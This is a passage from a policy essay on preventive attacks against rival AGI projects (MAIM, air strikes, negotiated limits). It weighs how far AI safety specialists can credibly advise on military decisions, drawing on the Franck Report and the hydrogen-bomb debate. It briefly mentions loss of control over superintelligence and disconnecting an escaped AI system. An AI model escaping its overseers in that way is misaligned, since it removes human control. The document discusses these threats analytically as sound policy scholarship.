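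Jackson argues that resilience could also reduce the disadvantage of coming second. He expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, as serious failures already are in other complex technologies. Suppose the first country to build advanced AI gains 100 a year from it but loses 40 a year to accidents and misuse. A second country starts two years later and gains only 80 a year, but loses 10. The second country would have the larger total net benefit after 14 years. Jackson's argument covers futures between extreme abundance and extinction, so it would not reassure someone who expected either. But in the futures it does cover, a government that could catch up by managing AI better would have little reason to bomb the leader.

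Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which combines resilience with defences against AI-enabled weapons, also draws on the Cold War. Mazarr wants to make sure that the United States keeps up in the race, but they put less weight on its position. They would favour measures that help avoid strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and that leave future leaders as many options as possible.

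Rideout is attractive when probabilities are unknown, because a government would benefit from protecting its power grid or finding a defence against drone swarms under many forecasts. To plan an air strike, it has to predict when a rival's project will become dangerous, and it cannot undo the strike if the prediction is wrong. But Rideout does not slow AI development, so it offers little to people who think that superintelligence built by anyone, including the United States, would probably be fatal, and who would therefore need a limit on AI itself.

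### Negotiated limits

In July 2025 China and the United States each published a formal statement of its aims for AI. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that both countries wrongly treated AI as a kind of weapon that inspectors can count and treaties can cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and the contest as one over compute, chip factories and talent. It also argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and hardware, and would gain from slowing others while it tried to speed up.

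The first argument is strong for talent and algorithms but weaker for chip factories and large data centres, which inspectors can count. The argument about China's motives applies mostly to an agreement without inspections. The United States would keep its lead if both countries really stopped, but China would catch up if it could cheat unnoticed. An agreement would therefore be worth much more to the United States if it could check Chinese compliance.

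In August CNAS judged that the prospects for American and Chinese diplomacy on AI had improved since the two leaders called for a channel for talks in May. It wants AGI on the agenda, but expects constant tension between rivalry and the need to coordinate. A channel falls far short of a limit on training, but it can reduce the risk of war because a government that notices something alarming can ask about it before deciding whether to attack. RAND explains in a newsletter about its study of the AGI race that the prisoners in the classic dilemma cannot communicate. Governments can, although talking does not make their promises binding.

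Agreements would probably be easiest to reach on dangers that benefit neither country, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Root also suggests that shared risks could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation. Limits on their own frontier models would be harder to agree on, because each country would have to give up something it wants.

Even a small chance of such a limit could be worth more than an attack. Suppose that negotiations have a 10 per cent chance of producing a ten-year halt, and that each year of the halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. The negotiations are then worth one point on average. The attack in the original example is worth two points before counting the risk of war. If it would end the negotiations, it must still be worth at least one point after counting that risk. If war is half as bad as the catastrophe, the highest acceptable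 added risk of war therefore falls from 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would itself rely on force as a last resort, so it would also carry a risk of war from enforcement. That risk could be smaller than the risk from an attack without a treaty, because inspectors would have confirmed the violation and the other great powers would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. If the violator were itself a great power, however, its promise not to retaliate would provide very little assurance.

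## How far AI safety specialists can advise on military matters

To use the break-even method, a government needs estimates of the danger from a rival's project, the delay an attack would cause and the added risk of war. No single profession can supply all three. Anyone who recommends a strike relies on at least seven separate judgements, and people who are good at one are often poor at another.

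### Who knows what

| Judgement | Who knows most about it | How well experience has tested that knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is the AI system? | AI researchers | Fairly well for existing systems, not at all for superintelligence |
| Would losing chips hold the project back? | AI researchers and chip analysts | Fairly well for past training, not for a time when AI does the research |
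| What would people do with a delay? | Safety researchers and diplomats, each for their own part | Hardly at all |
| Can the attacker find and destroy the targets? | Intelligence analysts and military planners | Well for bombs and buildings, less well for hidden projects |
| How would the rival respond? | Political scientists and specialists on the country | Often, with poor results |
| Would the attack be lawful? | International lawyers | Well for settled rules, poorly for disputed ones |
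| Would the risk be acceptable? | No profession | Experience cannot settle it |

AI safety specialists know most about the danger of frontier AI and its need for chips, and something about what researchers could do with extra time. Military planners know much more about destroying targets, and can estimate fairly precisely whether a given bomb will wreck an electricity substation. But they cannot tell from this whether an AI project will stop, which depends on where its developers keep copies of the weights and what other chips they can use.

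Nobody can reliably predict how a rival would respond. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He reported in 2005 that they did little better than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Specialists did no better in their own areas than experts from other areas did. A China scholar therefore deserves less deference on whether Beijing would retaliate than one might expect, but that is no reason for an AI researcher to feel confident about it.

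A recommendation can be no more certain than the least certain judgement it depends on. If a researcher is 95 per cent sure that a system is dangerous, but only 50 per cent sure that its owner would not start a war over an attack, the researcher can be at most 50 per cent sure that an attack would remove the danger without starting a war.

Philosophers can help with the last judgement by clarifying the choice. Cibralic (2026), in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, argues that national leaders owe special duties to their own citizens but must also prevent grave harm to people anywhere. Catastrophic and irreversible risk should limit which strategies a government may consider, and leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit. The argument counts against both reckless AI development and a strike that might start a nuclear war, so a leader facing both dangers would still have to choose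 between them.

### Judging outside one's field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) treats expertise as having enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Epistemic trespassers have both in one field but lack at least one in another, and give confident answers there anyway. One of the paper's examples is Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer.

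An AI safety specialist who recommends air strikes usually lacks the evidence and skill to judge whether they are justified. Some of the evidence is secret, including war plans and much of what intelligence agencies know about Chinese data centres, so even careful reading cannot replace it. Military planners have a similar problem with AI, because companies do not publish everything they know about unreleased models.

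Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should become less confident, unless they have a good defence. He considers three defences and thinks each is rarely available. One is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. A safety specialist might say this about deterrence theory, because nobody has tested it in a nuclear war. But outsiders find it much easier to dismiss a field than to judge it accurately, and this defence does not apply to what military planners know about bombs.

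Experts who make claims outside their own field may also defend themselves by saying that evidence from their field settles the question. Yudkowsky comes closest to this defence, because he thinks that superintelligence would kill everyone. Even if he is right, bombing a data centre might not prevent superintelligence, and other states might not let the bombing continue.

Ballantyne cites psychological experiments against the defence that general skills, such as careful reasoning about probabilities, work equally well in any field. Skills can transfer between very similar tasks. In one experiment, schoolboys who had learned how water bends light adjusted more quickly than others when an underwater target moved to a new depth. But skills transfer much less reliably when the subject changes. When researchers gave people the same puzzle in a medical and a military version, those who had solved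 one often failed to solve the other because they did not see that the two had the same structure.

People also apply familiar methods where they do not belong. When researchers asked schoolchildren how old a ship's captain was if the ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, about three-quarters gave a number. An AI researcher who uses a few assumed payoffs to calculate how a government will respond to bombing could be making a similar mistake, and so could a strategist who treats AI as a new kind of nuclear missile. The calculation and the analogy can both help show which assumptions matter, but neither is evidence of what leaders would do.

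### Reasons to speak anyway

Ballantyne thinks experts can investigate questions outside their fields, which he distinguishes from holding confident opinions about them. He suspects that people must trespass on other fields to answer most important questions. He calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from several fields. Whether to attack an AI project is such a question. If only people with expertise in every relevant field could discuss it, nobody could, and officials would have to decide with less help.

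Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more willing to excuse trespassers, who they think have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they require trespassers to know how and to whom they should defer, which includes taking the existing debate in the other field very seriously. By this standard, the MIRI researchers' draft treaty is more defensible than Yudkowsky's article. The draft deals with self-defence, civilian harm and retaliation, even if lawyers would reject some of its answers. The article proposed air strikes without explaining how many would be necessary or what would happen after the first one.

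Noah Smith, an economics writer, is more hostile to the concept of epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he describes Ballantyne's essay as an argument for staying in one's intellectual lane and asks who gets to draw the lanes. This summary is unfair, given how much trespassing Ballantyne accepts, but the question is a good one because people can claim a subject without being able to answer its main questions.

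The history of nuclear strategy shows why specialists should be free to advise outside their own fields. Many of the leading nuclear strategists of the 1950s and 1960s were civilians trained in other subjects. Thomas Schelling was an economist, Herman Kahn had trained as a physicist, and Albert Wohlstetter had studied mathematical logic. Some generals resented advice from people who had never held a military command. Yet many of the ideas that critics now use against MAIM, such as the need for weapons that survive a first strike, came from these outsiders.

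Critics of MAIM also go beyond their expertise. Mazarr is a defence strategist, but he bases much of his alternative to MAIM on forecasts about AI. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects that reaching superintelligence will probably require methods beyond the transformer design used in today's language models. He also thinks that biology, scientific discovery and strategic decisions are too complex for even a highly intelligent AI to produce straightforward results. He may be right, but AI researchers disagree about both points. His doubts about hitting hundreds of targets in China are much closer to his field and deserve more weight.

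Burdette and Demelash avoid this problem by leaving the technical forecast to others. Their conclusions about war can therefore be sound even if AI progress is slow, although they would then matter less.

### The atomic scientists

In June 1945, when the atomic bomb was still secret, a committee of seven scientists in Chicago sent a report to the American Secretary of War. The physicist James Franck chaired the committee, which included Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) advised against using the bomb on Japan without warning. It suggested demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations.

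In the 1945 Franck Report, Manhattan Project scientists wrote that they did "not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but they spoke anyway because they knew of a grave danger that almost nobody else had heard about. This reason applies less to most AI safety specialists today, since people debate the dangers of AI in public, but it does apply to company staff who see alarming results from an unreleased model.

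The Franck Report advised waiting to use the atomic bomb, whether or not an agreement to control nuclear weapons was likely. If countries could agree, a surprise attack would destroy the trust they needed. If they could not, an early attack would start the arms race sooner, even though the United States would gain from keeping its head start. As an argument against waiting, the committee said that Congress and the public might not pay for more research unless they saw that the bomb worked.

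Some of the committee's predictions were very good. It expected that other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had expected the Soviets to need about 20 years. The committee was also right that the United States could not keep its monopoly by buying up uranium.

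The committee's strategic predictions were less successful. It thought nuclear war favored the aggressor more than any other type of warfare, and that without an agreement the only apparent protection would be scattering industry and the populations of large cities. The United States never did this. Missiles in silos and submarines later made retaliation far more certain than the scientists expected, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, though that may be partly luck. Still, the scientists judged physics and industry better than strategy, as one would expect from Ballantyne's argument.

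The Franck Report had little effect on the decision to use the atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017), the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had already decided on 1 June to recommend using it without warning. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that scientists did have an official route to policymakers through the committee's Scientific Panel. On 16 June the panel, whose members included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, said it had no special competence in political and military problems, but it also reported that it saw no acceptable alternative to using the bomb directly. The disclaimer did not make this advice any better informed, including the panel's doubt that a demonstration would end the war, which was a judgement about Japanese leaders.

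American scientists faced a similar choice in 1949, when the government considered a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired, and in October the committee advised against the programme. Unlike most AI safety specialists who write about air strikes, its members had secret information and had been officially asked to comment.

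In October 1949, the General Advisory Committee of the US Atomic Energy Commission advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. Its advice combined technical, military and moral judgements. The members estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Most of them thought that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb, and warned that the new weapon might become one of genocide. In a separate statement, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it evil. President Truman ordered the work to go ahead in January 1950, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952.

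Mixing technical and moral judgements made the advice on the hydrogen bomb easier to attack, because readers could suspect that moral objections had influenced the technical estimates. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design, which Oppenheimer later described as "technically sweet". A government that had rejected the programme only because the old design looked doubtful would then have had to reconsider, even though the moral objection had not changed.

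Oppenheimer lost his security clearance in 1954, after hearings in which officials used his opposition to the hydrogen bomb against him. Other scientists could see that they too might lose their clearances for giving unwelcome advice.

These cases support speaking out about a danger more than they support recommending an attack. Franck and Oppenheimer argued for restraint with weapons they understood unusually well, whereas AI safety specialists who propose air strikes argue for using weapons they understand less well than military officers do. John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped found game theory and worked on the atomic bomb, is a closer precedent for them. He reportedly favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build up its nuclear forces. He expected a war to come anyway, but none did.

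### Open advocates and honest brokers

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, describes several ways for experts to take part in politics. His *Making sense of science in policy and politics* defines an issue advocate as someone who tries to reduce the available choices, often to one. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" clarifies the choices or adds new ones. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. Pielke considers advocacy essential to democracy and objects only to stealth advocates, who present their political preferences as scientific findings.

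The right role for AI safety specialists depends on the decision. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with abortion policy. People in a tornado's path mostly want the same thing, so a forecaster who knows where it is going can tell them to take shelter, but no scientific finding would settle a national argument about abortion. Disconnecting an escaped AI system from a domestic data centre is fairly close to the tornado case, while bombing a Chinese laboratory is much closer to the abortion case. According to 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, Pielke thinks experts must choose between open advocacy and honest brokerage when uncertainty is high and people disagree about values.

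Yudkowsky is an open advocate. The week TIME published his article, a reporter at a White House briefing asked about it, quoting the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die", and some people in the room laughed. Critics soon focused on air strikes and nuclear war, as Vice's headline did. Yudkowsky later stressed that he meant lawful and predictable force by states, not violence by individuals.

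An extreme remedy can lead people to dismiss a warning they might otherwise have considered. It can also attract attention that a milder article would not have received, and few articles about AI were raised at a White House briefing in early 2023. Nobody has measured which effect was larger. A specialist who wants officials to take the danger seriously should at least expect many of them to judge the warning by the military proposal attached to it.

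Some criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book was more useful. Clark, whose company builds the kind of AI that they want governments to ban, describes himself as more optimistic than they are but praises the book's clarity. His main question is "how do we get there?". He points out that people can easily experiment with AI and that computers, the main equipment they need, are widely available. This criticism is about enforcement, which AI safety specialists know less about than the danger itself.

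*Superintelligence Strategy* had more varied authors. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher. Schmidt had chaired a Pentagon advisory board and a national commission on AI and security, and Wang's company sold AI services to the American armed forces. They therefore knew more about government than most AI researchers, but none of them had made a career in deterrence theory or military operations.

Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks also had interests in the subject. Schmidt had invested in AI and defence companies, and Wang's company could profit from the military use of AI that the paper recommended. Hendrycks had advised both Wang's company and xAI, an AI developer founded by Elon Musk. These interests do not explain the whole argument, because many AI investors would be worse off if states sabotaged AI projects. Readers still need to know about them to judge how independent the advice is.

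Hendrycks's later defence of MAIM appeared in AI Frontiers. A note below the article discloses that he edits the magazine and that his Center for AI Safety funds it, so publication there is not an independent check on the argument. But AI Frontiers also published Arnold's criticism of MAIM.

The article goes well beyond AI. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that a threat of sabotage can be a "proportionate and justifiable response". Under existing law, training a model is not an armed attack. They may mean that governments will come to see it as one, which is a political forecast, or that sabotage would be lawful self-defence, which needs support from lawyers. They also say that disrupting a fully automated AI research programme "would clearly be warranted". They are very confident about a decision that depends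 on finding the right target and predicting how a nuclear power would react.

Delaney is closer to an honest broker. He gives a probability for each of his premises and invites others to assess them. He also recommends different measures to supporters and opponents of MAIM. Frelinger and Mueller want to leave future leaders with as many options as possible, which sounds like Pielke's idea of brokerage, but they also recommend one strategy over others, so they are partly advocates.

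Honest brokers can also cause trouble by listing an air strike among the options. An official may start to consider something that had seemed absurd, and a foreign government may mistake the list for a plan. The Chinese commentary on Stokes's report shows how easily this can happen. But omitting the strike would be dishonest if officials were already discussing it. A broker can reduce the problem by listing the likely consequences, including retaliation, next to each option.

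### When a warning makes an attack more likely

Clark uses the RAND study of preventive attack to describe a dilemma for people who advise governments about AI. They can explain how powerful AI might become, or they can say little and hope that the technology brings stability. The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. A safety specialist who persuades leaders of all this may therefore make an attack more likely, even without mentioning one.

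The earlier example shows how this could happen. The declining state attacks only if it thinks its rival's AGI is more than 60 per cent likely to shift the balance of power. Suppose its leader puts the chance at 50 per cent, and an adviser's alarming briefing then raises that estimate to 70 per cent. An attack now seems worthwhile, although nothing about the rival's project has changed.

The leader's other beliefs matter too, especially about how much their country would lose in a war. According to the study Clark quotes, states are most likely to attack when they think force is "a cost-effective solution" to their decline. An adviser who explains only how decisive AGI could be therefore leaves out much of what the leader needs to know, including how short a delay a strike might cause, whether nuclear deterrence would survive, and how quickly other countries could catch up.

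Leaders' responses also depend on which danger they are warned about. If they hear that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, they have a reason to race and to attack anyone who gets ahead. They have much less reason to race if they hear that its builders would probably lose control of it, but they may still want to stop a rival, as Yudkowsky does.

Advisers' silence would probably not prevent these reactions for long. AI companies openly discuss building AGI, and leaders who first took it seriously during a crisis would have little time to check what they heard. An adviser who deliberately understated the danger to prevent a war would be what Pielke calls a stealth advocate. Officials who discovered this might also distrust the adviser's later assurances that a rival's project was harmless.

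RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) recommends that policymakers debate competing strategies "with humility and caution", but prepare to change their plans if events force it. Advisers can help by recommending preparations that do not depend on a forecast of sudden dominance. For example, they can warn a government about AI while advising it to disperse and protect its own data centres, which would make an attack less attractive to its rivals.

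### Norms for giving advice

Conditional advice lets specialists contribute without claiming knowledge they lack. Ballantyne counts a claim such as "if another field shows that p is true, then q follows" as part of the expert's own field. A safety researcher could tell a government how much progress would probably slow if an attack kept 90 per cent of a laboratory's chips out of use for two years. Military planners would have to say whether an attack could do that. However, people forget the conditions, as TechRadar did with Stokes's assumption about AGI.

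Advisers should also state how confident they are, preferably in numbers and separately for each judgement. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be invaded. When Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. A president who read "serious possibility" in a briefing about a Chinese AI project could misunderstand it just as badly. Because numbers can make a guess look like a measurement, advisers also need to explain where each one came from.

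AI safety specialists could show how well they predict political and military events by publishing forecasts. Ballantyne compares experts who make claims outside their field to a classical pianist who claims to play jazz, and suggests asking the pianist to start playing. An AI specialist cannot prove an ability to predict the consequences of bombing China, but could forecast smaller matters, such as how Beijing will respond to the next export controls. Several years of good forecasts would be some evidence of judgement outside AI, but little evidence of an ability to predict what would happen in a nuclear crisis, which is much rarer and more extreme.

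Disclosing interests is easier, and some organisations already do it. In its report on the prisoner's dilemma, RAND says that details of its AGI centre's funding are public and that donors have no influence over its findings. RAND has received grants from the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which also funds a great deal of AI safety research. Readers can use disclosures to decide where to be careful, but not to determine whether an argument is wrong. Military analysts should disclose their interests too, since many depend on defence contracts or hope for government jobs.

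Ballantyne suggests that people should never work alone on questions outside their field, and joint work may improve advice more than the other norms do. A colleague from another field can point out missing evidence before publication. RAND brings technologists, strategists, economists and political scientists together to study AGI. The volume by Kreps and colleagues includes specialists in AI, international relations and national security, and their disagreement about where the main danger lies is more informative than a joint statement that hides it.

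AI companies have also begun to consult security specialists. OpenAI drew on interviews with senior national security leaders for a February 2026 paper, partly to help technology companies understand the wider effects of AI. Such interviews can correct mistakes, but the company chooses whom to interview and has a commercial interest in what governments decide.

Agreement within one institution is also weaker evidence than it looks. Abraham and colleagues thank Burdette, Frelinger, Karl Mueller and Sytsma for their help, and all four have written other RAND studies on the same subject. They have probably influenced one another, so five RAND papers that reached the same conclusion would not count as five independent opinions. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), another RAND paper, tries to turn polarised arguments about AGI into concrete strategies.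 That work would be most useful if people from outside RAND, including MIRI and its critics, took part.

Secrecy also limits joint work. Most AI safety researchers cannot see targeting information, and a government would not share it with them just to improve published research. It could give a few researchers security clearances and have them work with military planners, but those researchers could then say less in public. A government would therefore need both cleared specialists to check its plans and independent ones to criticise them openly.

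Specialists can argue for or against an attack while accepting that officials who answer to the public should make the choice. Franck's committee took this position on the atomic bomb. It wanted the country's highest political leaders to weigh the bomb's use, not to have it decided on military tactics alone. Leaving the choice to officials does not guarantee a good decision, because they depend on advisers and may have only hours to act, and some governments answer to their citizens much less than others. But a president can hear from AI researchers, officers, diplomats and lawyers, and can ask each group about the part it knows best. The people most alarmed by an AI project should not be the only ones to estimate the risk of bombing it.
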